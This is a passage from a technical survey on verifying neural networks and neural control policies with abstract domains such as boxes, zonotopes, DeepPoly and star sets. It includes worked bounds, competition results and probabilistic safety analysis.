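ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄) ≤ (0.5x₃ + 1) + (0.5x₄ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic cannot reproduce.

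At an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the top side of the triangle, u(x − l)/(u − l). The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound:

y ≥ λx, for some λ between 0 and 1.

DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound, y ≥ λx, for each unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u]. Keeping the bounds for both λ = 0 and λ = 1 would make the analysis exponential, because a sum of p ReLU outputs would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. DeepPoly chooses the one that leaves the smaller area, which is λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. Every λ from 0 to 1 is sound, so later methods tune the slope. The best known, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all the unstable nodes by gradient descent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

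The halving loop shows how much the slope can matter. With slope λ at both nodes, back-substitution gives

x′ ≤ x − 0.5λx + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = (0.75 − 0.5λ)x + 0.25 ≤ 1 − 0.5λ,

and the lower bound is the mirror image. Here u = −l, so DeepPoly chooses λ = 0 and finds [−1, 1], which only just proves the invariant. With λ = 1 the bounds are exact, [−0.5, 0.5]. With λ = 0.5 they are [−0.75, 0.75], the same as for the zonotope. This is no coincidence, because λ = u/(u − l) is the slope of DeepZ's strip. The DeepPoly paper similarly notes that DeepZ has exactly the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks as Fast-Lin, a method based on linear approximations, although the two work very differently.

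### Star sets and general polyhedra

A star set has the same formula as a zonotope, but the symbols obey a system of linear constraints instead of each ranging over [−1, 1]. The affine rule is the same and still exact. At an unstable ReLU, the output becomes a new symbol ε with the constraints

ε ≥ 0, ε ≥ x and ε ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

A star set keeps the whole triangle, so it loses less precision than a zonotope or a single lower bound. For the halving loop it gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5]. But the range of a neuron is no longer a simple sum of absolute values, so the analysis may have to solve two linear programs for every neuron, one for l and one for u, each containing all the constraints so far.

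Octatopes and hexatopes reduce computation by restricting the constraints on the symbols. An octatope allows only octagon constraints, and a hexatope allows only bounds on the difference between two symbols. Octagons work here because they describe only the symbols, while the coefficients represent the weighted sums. The restriction lets an octatope analysis solve its linear programs with faster network-flow algorithms.

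The triangle is the best convex description of one ReLU considered alone, but it misses relations between ReLUs. In the halving loop, one of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is always 0, and their difference is always x. Two separate triangles do not imply this. A general polyhedron can contain any linear constraints between neurons, including

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

from which x′ = 0.5x follows exactly. To find such constraints, an analysis has to treat several ReLUs of a layer together. For a polyhedron it can divide the set by the sign of each unstable input, apply the exact formula to every part and compute the smallest polyhedron around the results. The cost is exponential, and Singh and colleagues call it prohibitive for larger networks. Practical analysers sometimes treat small groups of ReLUs jointly instead.

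Tropical polyhedra can represent a ReLU exactly but lose precision at affine layers, because their constraints compare maxima, such as max(x + 1, y) ≤ max(z, 3).

### Finite unions

All these domains except tropical polyhedra describe convex sets, so they have to include points between the two pieces of the ReLU's graph. A union of several elements can avoid this. At an unstable node, the analysis splits an element into a part with x ≥ 0, where y = x, and a part with x ≤ 0, where y = 0. Affine layers then act on each part separately. The proof with two half-intervals in the previous section used a union of two boxes.

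If the analysis never merges parts and the underlying domain can represent each cut exactly, as star sets and polyhedra can, it computes the exact output set. But N unstable nodes can produce 2ᴺ parts. *Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes the compromise in the AI2 analyser, which lets the user limit the number of parts. Once the analyser reaches the limit, it has to join some parts, which loses precision.

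A union can also describe the inputs. The DeepPoly paper proves that a network recognises a particular handwritten 3 even if every pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the image then rotates by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too coarse to prove this, even when Singh and colleagues computed its bounds from 10,000 small ranges of angle. The proof succeeded with 220 boxes, one for every half degree, each computed from 300 smaller ranges. It took about eight minutes.

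### Cost for a whole network

The estimates below are for a network with n inputs and L layers of n neurons each, and they omit constant factors in the running time.

| Domain | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 numbers per neuron | n²L |
| Octagon | about 2n² constraints per layer | n³L |
| Template polyhedron with m faces | m numbers per layer | mL optimisation problems |
| Zonotope | n numbers per noise symbol, with up to nL symbols besides the inputs' | n³L² |
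| Linear bounds per neuron | the network's weights and a few numbers per neuron | n³L² |
| Star set | a zonotope and up to 3 constraints per unstable node | zonotope cost plus up to 2nL linear programs |
| General polyhedron | exponential in the worst case | exponential in the worst case |
| Union of k elements | k times the storage of one | k times the time for one |

Zonotopes and linear bounds have the same estimated operation count for different reasons. By layer i, a zonotope may have n·i noise symbols, so multiplying its coefficients by the weights takes about n³i operations. For linear bounds, back-substitution passes through up to L layers at n² operations each, and the analysis repeats it for each of the nL neurons. The analysis can stop the substitution early and use the numerical bounds at that point, which saves time but loses some precision.

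### No domain always gives the tightest bound

One abstract element is more precise than another if its set lies inside the other's. This is only a partial order, because two sets may each contain points that the other excludes. DeepPoly and zonotopes can each represent shapes that the other cannot. The triangle that DeepPoly uses for λ = 0 is not a zonotope, since it has no centre of symmetry. A zonotope with three noise symbols can have six sides, while a DeepPoly element that relates just two variables has at most four.

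The domains' results also follow no fixed ranking. On the halving loop, zonotopes were more precise than linear bounds with λ = 0 and less precise than linear bounds with λ = 1. In one network from the monograph by Singh and colleagues, boxes even beat zonotopes. Its inputs are x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7], its first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and its two outputs are

o₀ = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) + 0.5 and o₁ = 2 ReLU(s) − ReLU(d) − 1,

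and the task is to prove that o₀ is always larger. They report that boxes fail, because the intervals for the two outputs are [0.6, 2.3] and [−1.3, 1.6]. But that comparison discards the relation between the outputs. Subtracting them first gives

o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(d).

With ReLU(s) in [0.1, 1.3] and ReLU(d) in [0, 0.5], even a box gives this a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, which is the true minimum. The zonotope bound is only about 0.12 because DeepZ's strip includes negative values of ReLU(d). Linear bounds give 0.2 with λ = 0, which DeepPoly uses for this node. With λ = 1 they give −0.6, which would prove nothing.

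An analyser can guard against such cases by keeping both a box and a zonotope and using the tighter bound for each neuron.

### One network, two zonotope rules

Anderson and colleagues use a small network to show that one zonotope can be too imprecise. Its two outputs are scores for A and B, so it can serve as a policy that chooses between two actions. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and two hidden nodes:

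h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ + 1),

A = h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 3 and B = −h₁ + h₂ + 1.2.

The task is to prove that the policy always chooses B. Subtracting the scores gives the margin

B − A = 4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂,

which has to stay positive. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1.

The input of the first node ranges over [−2, 2] and that of the second over [1, 4], so h₁ is in [0, 2] and h₂ in [1, 4]. Boxes fail to prove the property because the smallest margin over this box is 4.2 − 4 − 0.4 = −0.2. That margin occurs at h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 4, but no input produces both values, since the first requires x₂ = 0 and the second requires x₂ = 1.

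Anderson and colleagues then try one zonotope, with a ReLU rule based on a join. The rule cuts the zonotope where the first node's input changes sign, applies the ReLU to each part and covers both results with one new zonotope. The proof fails because the output set contains the point A = B = 1.2, where the margin is 0. That point corresponds to h₁ = h₂ = 2, which no input produces.

Two zonotopes are enough to prove that the margin is positive if the analysis does not join them. The first node is active only where x₂ is at most 2/3, so one zonotope, built from the inputs with x₂ in [0, 2/3], covers this case. The margin on it is 2.1 − 2x₁ + 5.7x₂, which is at least 0.1. Where the node is inactive, h₁ = 0 and the margin is at least 4.2 − 0.4 = 3.8.

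However, a calculation with DeepZ's rule shows that a single zonotope can also do it. The inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so the inputs of the hidden nodes are

z₁ = 0.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂ and z₂ = 2.5 + 1.5ε₂.

The second node is always active, so h₂ = z₂. The first is unstable with l = −2 and u = 2. This gives λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, and therefore

h₁ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.75ε₂ + 0.5ε₃.

Substituting into the margin gives

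B − A = 2.95 − 0.5ε₁ + 1.35ε₂ − ε₃,

whose minimum is 2.95 − 0.5 − 1.35 − 1 = 0.1. The bound is exact, and the policy always chooses B.

The failed and successful attempts use the same domain, network and number of zonotopes, and differ only in the abstract transformer for the ReLU. The domain already contained a zonotope that could prove the property, but the join did not produce it. Linear bounds also give exactly 0.1, whatever the slope of the lower bound on the ReLU, because both hidden nodes have negative coefficients in the margin and so only their upper bounds matter.

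### Measured precision and speed, 2018 to 2019

The DeepPoly paper compared four analysers on image classifiers, using the first 100 test images from both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). For each correctly classified image, the analyser tried to prove that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by at most ε.

On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden nodes, DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest. DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 used zonotopes, as DeepZ did, but with general-purpose rules for the ReLU. It proved much less than DeepZ and took longer, so the domain alone did not determine the result, as in the two-action example.

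DeepPoly outperformed DeepZ on larger fully connected networks. With ε = 0.01, it proved 69% of the properties of a network with 1,810 hidden nodes, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times as fast. The gap in properties proved was wider for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. On one that used the hyperbolic tangent, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties at ε = 0.015 and DeepZ proved 1%.

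Convolutional networks gave a different picture. The paper reports these results for its largest ones, with average times in seconds:

| Images | Hidden nodes | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
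| CIFAR10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

DeepZ was 3 to 10 times as fast as DeepPoly. Singh and colleagues explain that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and that zonotope analysis exploits this better. DeepZ also proved slightly more properties at ε = 0.2, and on a smaller MNIST network it did so for ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.12, however, DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%. The paper's claim that DeepPoly is "always more precise" on its benchmarks is therefore too strong. All the networks on which DeepZ proved more were trained with DiffAI, which itself uses zonotope analysis, and this may have favoured DeepZ.

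### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Results from VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers, show how the domains have performed since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 16 main benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so the maximum total is 1,600. "Solved" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

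| Tool | Main method | Score | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | logical search combined with abstraction | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | several zonotope domains | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | sampling, without sound proofs | 593.3 | 1,439 |

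Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN, report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won every edition of VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025. Back-substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly, so a verifier can repeat it for thousands of cases. Solving linear programs for star sets is harder to speed up this way.

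The scores compare whole tools, and the domain is only one part of each. The first two ran on graphics processors, while PyRAT and nnenum ran on machines without them. Nnenum entered only 11 of the 16 benchmarks. It solved more problems than NNV but scored lower, and the two swap ranks if the judges allow for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 2026, so the ranking may also be out of date.

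Tools for closed loops use a wider range of set descriptions because they must track the plant as well as the network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools that took part in an unranked friendly competition with 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but analyses the network with zonotopes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose noise symbols may be multiplied together, for both. Immrax has one method based on intervals and another based on polytopes (bounded polyhedra), and both take their network bounds from CROWN.

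## Proofs about a policy acting over time

To follow a policy through several decisions, an analysis alternates between the network and the plant. It starts with an abstract element that covers the initial states. The network's abstract transformer turns this element into a description of the possible actions. The plant's abstract transformer then combines states and actions into a description of the next states, which becomes the network's input at the next step. The analysis is sound by the same induction as before, because one step of the closed loop is a longer sequence of sound operations. Precision is harder to maintain, since each step starts from a set that already includes the over-approximation from earlier steps.

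Many controlled systems also keep changing between the policy's decisions. In a sample-and-hold loop, the policy reads the state x at fixed intervals and holds its action u constant until the next reading, while the state follows a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u). A safety proof has to cover the states between readings too, because a drone can hit an obstacle between two readings. The analysis therefore has to compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that covers the state at every moment.

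### Tracking the state and the action together

The halving loop, x′ = x + u with a policy whose action is always −0.5x, shows what the network analysis has to pass on to the plant. Interval arithmetic failed on this loop even though its range for the action, [−0.5, 0.5], was exact. The zonotope that succeeded, with x = ε₁, describes the action as

u = −0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃,

which ranges over [−0.75, 0.75]. As a description of the action alone, this is worse than the interval. But it also implies that the action equals −0.5x plus an error of at most 0.25. Adding x gives x′ = 0.5x plus the same error, and hence the earlier bound of [−0.75, 0.75]. If the analysis passed only the range of u to the plant, it would get [−1.75, 1.75].

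A tight range for the network's output is of limited use in a closed loop if the analysis does not track how the action depends on the state.

The same calculation works at every later step. On an interval [−r, r], the two ReLU rules add an error of at most r/4, so the next bound is 0.5r + 0.25r = 0.75r. After ten steps the computed bound is about 0.056, while the true bound is about 0.001. Though much larger, the computed bound still proves that the state approaches 0, which the proof with two half-intervals could not do.

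*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) applies this idea to the whole loop. Its symbolic zonotopes preserve linear dependence between the network and the plant over many steps, and its polynotopes preserve polynomial dependence.

### The wrapping effect

The halving loop has one state variable, so its set of states is always an interval. With two or more variables, the true set can change shape from step to step, and the analysis has to enclose it in a shape the domain can represent. The next step starts from this enclosure, including any states outside the true set. Repeated enclosure can make the error grow, which is called the wrapping effect.

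Suppose that a policy and its plant together rotate the state (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin and reduce its distance from the origin by 20%:

x′ = 0.8(x − y)/√2 and y′ = 0.8(x + y)/√2.

Every trajectory spirals in towards the origin. The starting set is the square with both variables in [−1, 1]. After one step, the true set is a smaller square, rotated by 45°, whose corners are 0.8·√2 ≈ 1.13 from the origin. The smallest box around it has both variables in [−1.13, 1.13], which is larger than the starting set. The box grows by 13% at every step, so after eight steps the analysis gives bounds of ±2.68, while the true bounds are ±0.17. The analysis makes a stable system look unstable, even though each box is the smallest possible one for its step.

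An octagon avoids the error here because it has faces at 45 degrees, so it can represent both orientations of the square exactly. Multi-step analysis also avoids it. Two steps together rotate the state by 90 degrees and map the square onto a smaller upright square, so an analysis that encloses the set only after every second step finds the exact bounds, ±0.64. It still has to check the states in between for safety, but it can then discard the box used for that check. However, the analysis needs a single symbolic description of several passes through the network and plant, which becomes large.

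A zonotope can also follow the rotation exactly, because the rotation is linear. With a ReLU network in the loop, however, the noise symbols from unstable nodes accumulate. A policy with 50 unstable nodes would add 1,000 symbols in 20 steps. Tools limit this growth through order reduction, which keeps the symbols with the largest coefficients and replaces the others with a box. If the discarded symbols have coefficient vectors g₁, …, gₘ, the half-width of the box in variable i is

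|g₁ᵢ| + … + |gₘᵢ|,

and the box needs only one new symbol per variable. The result is sound because the box contains everything that the discarded symbols could produce. But order reduction is itself a re-enclosure, so it brings back some of the wrapping effect. For example, two symbols with coefficients (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) describe a diamond with an area of 0.08, and the box that replaces them has an area of 0.16.

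*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) computes both exact and over-approximated reachable sets for linear plants. A constrained zonotope is a zonotope with linear equations between its noise symbols, so, like a star set, it can describe shapes without a centre of symmetry. Linear programs then check whether the computed sets avoid the unsafe region.

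### Curved sets

Nonlinear plants curve the set of states, and shapes with flat faces fit curved sets poorly. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the plant computes y = x², so the pairs (x, y) form an arc of a parabola. A zonotope can cover the arc with x = ε₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, but this fills a rectangle and loses the relation between x and y. A polynomial zonotope can multiply its symbols together, so it can represent the arc exactly as x = ε₁ and y = ε₁². A later operation that computes y − x² then gives exactly 0, instead of the interval [−1, 1] that the rectangle gives.

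A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. For a differential equation, the analysis expands the solution in powers of time and of the starting state to get the polynomial, then bounds the omitted terms. The polynomial preserves the dependence on the starting state from one step to the next, so the wrapping effect mainly affects the remainder, which is small when the time steps are short.

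Both representations take much more computation as the number of variables grows. A general polynomial of degree 3 in 12 variables has 455 coefficients, and a Taylor model needs one such polynomial for every state variable. Tools therefore limit the degree and move the higher-degree terms into the remainder.

### One step of a closed-loop tool

A single pendulum, one of the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, is simple enough to show how CROWN-Reach joins its linear bounds for the network to its Taylor models for the plant. The state consists of the angle θ from the upright position and the angular speed ω. With the benchmark's constants, the pendulum obeys

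θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where T is a torque that the policy updates every 0.05 seconds. The starting angles range from 1 to 1.175 and the starting speeds from 0 to 0.2. The task is to prove that the angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start.

The starting set becomes

θ = 1.0875 + 0.0875ε₁ and ω = 0.1 + 0.1ε₂.

CROWN then computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output, each a linear expression in θ and ω. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the two bounds have the same slopes and amount to

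T = −0.6θ − 0.5ω + r, with r in [−0.02, 0.02].

Substituting the starting set gives T = −0.7025 − 0.0525ε₁ − 0.05ε₂ + r, so the torque and the state share the symbols ε₁ and ε₂.

Flow*, the library that CROWN-Reach uses for the plant, solves the differential equation with this torque held constant. Expanded to second order in time, the angle is

θ(t) = θ + ωt + (sin θ + 4T)t² + remainder.

Over 0.05 seconds the remainder is smaller than 0.00001. At the end of the step,

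θ = 1.088 + 0.087ε₁ + 0.0045ε₂, to within 0.001, and

ω = −0.092 − 0.017ε₁ + 0.08ε₂, to within 0.01.

These expressions and their error intervals are the input for the next decision. The speed is now uncertain by about ±0.11. If the tool had passed only the range of the torque to the plant, the uncertainty would have been about ±0.15, because the calculation would have allowed the fastest starting speed to coincide with the weakest braking torque.

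Twenty such steps cover the full second. CROWN-Reach proved the property for the benchmark's actual network in 0.65 seconds. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the starting set and analyses the parts in parallel. It also runs simulations to look for a counterexample.

### What the tools proved in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues published their results for the closed-loop competition in July 2026. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof. "Unknown" means the tool stopped without a proof or a counterexample, and a dash means the report contains no result.

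| System | State variables | Horizon | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU policy | 4 | 20 s | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | 1 s | 20 | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
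| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | 227.2, smaller starting set | unknown | – |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |

(The CROWN-Reach entry for the cart-pole appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which seems to be the same benchmark.)

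All three tools also showed that two other policies violate their specifications, one for an airplane with 12 state variables and one for the double pendulum. Finding each counterexample took less than 7 seconds. CORA first finds a violating run by ordinary simulation and then repeats it with set-based analysis, because numerical errors could make a simulation wrong.

CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but it could handle the 4-variable cart-pole only after the range of every starting variable was shrunk to 40% of its original width. The number of state variables therefore does not explain which systems were hard. The cart-pole's policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis passes through the network 500 times, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent control steps make the computed sets more conservative.

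Splitting the starting set into smaller parts made several of the proofs possible. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach used 240 boxes for the cart with the rotating weight and 72 for the double pendulum. In the navigation task, CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the standard policy but only 25 for a policy trained on sets of inputs rather than single points. Splitting becomes impractical with many variables, because halving the range of each of 12 variables already gives 4,096 parts.

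Whether the proof failed also depended on the size of the starting set. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor correct when six of its variables started anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, but succeeded when the range was −0.004 to 0.004. The smaller set is a hundred times narrower in each dimension, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original volume.

The spacecraft benchmark remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, which limits speed according to distance from the other spacecraft, but that is probably only part of the reason. CORA's computed set grew rapidly even though its simulations looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the same condition after halving the range of starting velocities.

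The fourth tool, Immrax, analysed a model in which the policy updates its action continuously. The single pendulum violates its specification in this model, although the other three tools proved that it meets the specification when the policy updates its action only at sampled times. Immrax's result for attitude control is unclear because the report's table lists a violation but the text describes a proof.

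In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, a policy gives a pilot climb and descent advice. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, which the tools simplified by fixing one rule for choosing among them. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the policy safe when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always picks the worst one.

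The policies in this competition are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster and cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Every specification covers at most 40 seconds, so none of these results proves safety for all time.

### Policies and environments that involve chance

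Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and some machines occasionally fail to carry out an action correctly. In such a system, a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state may exist but be very unlikely. A more useful property to prove is that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps stays below some limit.

For a single starting state, this probability follows from a simple recursion. Let E(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses a in s. Then Pₖ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe and P₀(s) = 0 if it is not. For a safe state and k ≥ 1,

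Pₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Pₖ₋₁(E(s, a)).

The set of starting states is infinite, however, so the calculation has to work with abstract elements.

Bacci and Parker began with policies that always choose the same action in the same state but run on faulty hardware (*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). In their experiments, the machine carried out each action twice with probability 0.2. Their method, MOSAIC, covers the starting states with boxes and splits each box until the policy chooses a single action throughout each part. To find these parts, they add a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the policy chooses a given action. If the bounds on this output allow both positive and negative values, the algorithm halves the box and tries again.

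Interval arithmetic then gives a new box for each possible outcome of the action. The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each state has several options and each option leads to the next states with fixed probabilities. The options here represent the different parts of a box, any of which could contain the real state, rather than the policy's actions. The highest failure probability over all ways of choosing options is an upper bound on the failure probability from any real state in the starting box.

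Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and a cart-pole, with a horizon of only seven steps. The pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, which split the starting boxes with high bounds. The cart-pole's MDP had up to about 75,000 states. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, so no sequence of faults could make the policy fail from there within seven steps.

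A policy that chooses at random needs a richer model, because its probabilities can differ from one state in a box to the next. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability. Suppose that in every state of a box B the policy brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 and otherwise accelerates. Braking leads back to B, and accelerating leads to a box that contains an unsafe state. The worst case for one step is 0.10. For two steps it is

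0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

If the policy accelerated with probability 0.05 at every step from some real state, the probability of failure from that state would be at most 0.0975, so the bound can be much higher than the true probability, though never lower.

To find the ranges, the method computes bounds [lᵢ, uᵢ] on the network's score for each action i. The policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of action j is therefore at most

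exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ exp(lᵢ)).

(The published formula has 1 − lᵢ in place of lᵢ, which is probably a misprint because it could make the bound too low.) If the range for some action is wider than a chosen threshold, the algorithm splits the set again. It samples 1,000 states to find the cut that best separates those with high and low probabilities.

The proof that the interval MDP gives an upper bound on the failure probability is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, a set counts as failed if it contains an unsafe state. With k steps left, for any real state s in the set, one option in the model corresponds to the part that contains s, and the policy's true probabilities at s lie within the ranges for that part. Each possible next state lies in one of the next sets, where the bound for k − 1 steps holds. The maximum over all options and all permitted probabilities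 is therefore at least the true failure probability. The published proof instead takes the upper end of every range at once, which can give probabilities that add up to more than 1, but the theorem does not need that choice.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how far these bounds can be from the true probability. In one experiment, the policy hits a ball to keep it bouncing, and the analysis covers 20 steps from a large set of starting heights and speeds. Using octagons, the analysis proved in 33 minutes that the failure probability is 0. Using boxes with the same settings, it gave an upper bound of 0.63. Both runs saved time by merging a new set into an earlier one that contained it. Without merging, the analysis with boxes lowered the bound to 0.006 but took 91 minutes.

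For a cruise-control policy over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the sets and settings. The best bound took about two and a half hours to compute. For an inverted pendulum over six steps, boxes gave a bound of 0.057 in about 70 minutes, and attempts with other domains or finer splitting ran out of time. Horizons this short would cover only a small part of most real tasks.

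*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tighter upper bounds on the failure probability over longer horizons. The method divides the state space into a finite number of cells before training and trains the network on the cells rather than on individual states. The verifier can then evaluate the network once per cell, without bounding its outputs over a continuous set, and can reuse cells it has already visited, which keeps the MDP smaller. It computes two types of upper bound. The method applies only to policies trained this way, not to arbitrary existing networks.

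All these methods build their models out to a fixed number of steps. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, remove that restriction for systems whose state variables are bounded integers. They group states by the answers to a finite list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x + y ≤ 1. There are finitely many combinations of answers, so the abstract model is finite and the algorithm can compute its highest failure probability over unlimited time. If this probability is below the permitted limit, the policy is safe.

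If the computed probability is above the limit, the algorithm checks whether the danger is real. It collects abstract paths to unsafe states until their total probability exceeds the limit. Some of these paths may be impossible in the real system or under the policy. Others may be possible only from different starting states. For example, two paths with probability 0.06 each appear to exceed a limit of 0.10 together, but if no starting state allows both, neither path alone exceeds it. The algorithm then adds questions that separate those starting states and repeats the analysis.

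Vinzent and colleagues run the algorithm with different limits to obtain both upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. The lower bound helps show how much of a high upper bound is due to the abstraction. By contrast, Bacci and Parker note that the smaller value they can compute from the interval MDP is not necessarily a lower bound.

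## In what sense the domain is the space of proofs

A short argument suggests that choosing an abstract domain also decides which safety proofs are possible:

1. A closed loop is safe for all time exactly when it has an inductive invariant without unsafe states. Any such invariant proves safety, and the reachable set of a safe loop is itself one.
2. An analyser considers only sets that its domain can describe.
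3. The analyser can therefore succeed only if the domain contains an adequate element, meaning one whose concretisation is an inductive invariant without unsafe states.

On this reading, the domain is a space of possible proofs, and the analysis searches it. "Proof space" is not a technical term of abstract interpretation. Azadeh Farzan, Zachary Kincaid and Andreas Podelski defined the term differently in 2015, for programs with an unlimited number of parallel threads, as a collection of proven facts about short pieces of a program, together with everything that follows from them by a few simple rules.

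Treating the domain as the space of proofs matches a distinction in logic between a proof system and the procedure that searches it for proofs. Monniaux (2022) points out in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* that the system can be complete even when the procedure is not. The domain corresponds to the proof system, and devices such as widening belong to the search procedure.

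Ranzato (2020), in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, turns the argument into a theorem for domains in which every set has a smallest covering element. With F for one step of the loop and S₀ for the starting states, let

G(a) = α(S₀) ⊔ α(F(γ(a))).

The domain contains an adequate element exactly when the least fixpoint of G describes no unsafe state. If a is adequate, then γ(a) contains S₀ and F(γ(a)), so G(a) ⊑ a. The least fixpoint lies below every element with this property, so it lies below a and describes no unsafe state. Conversely, the least fixpoint always describes an inductive invariant, so if it describes no unsafe state, it is adequate and serves as the proof.

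G depends only on the loop, the starting set and the domain, so a better algorithm cannot find a proof that the domain does not contain. The theorem applies to boxes and to template polyhedra whose bounds may be infinite, but not to zonotopes or general polyhedra, because some sets have no smallest cover in those domains. Such a domain may still contain an adequate element, but there may be no single least candidate to test.

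### A safe loop that no box can prove safe

Take a plant z′ = z + u with state z = (x, y), and let k = 0.9/√2, which is about 0.636. The policy is

u₁ = (k − 1)x − ky and u₂ = kx + (k − 1)y.

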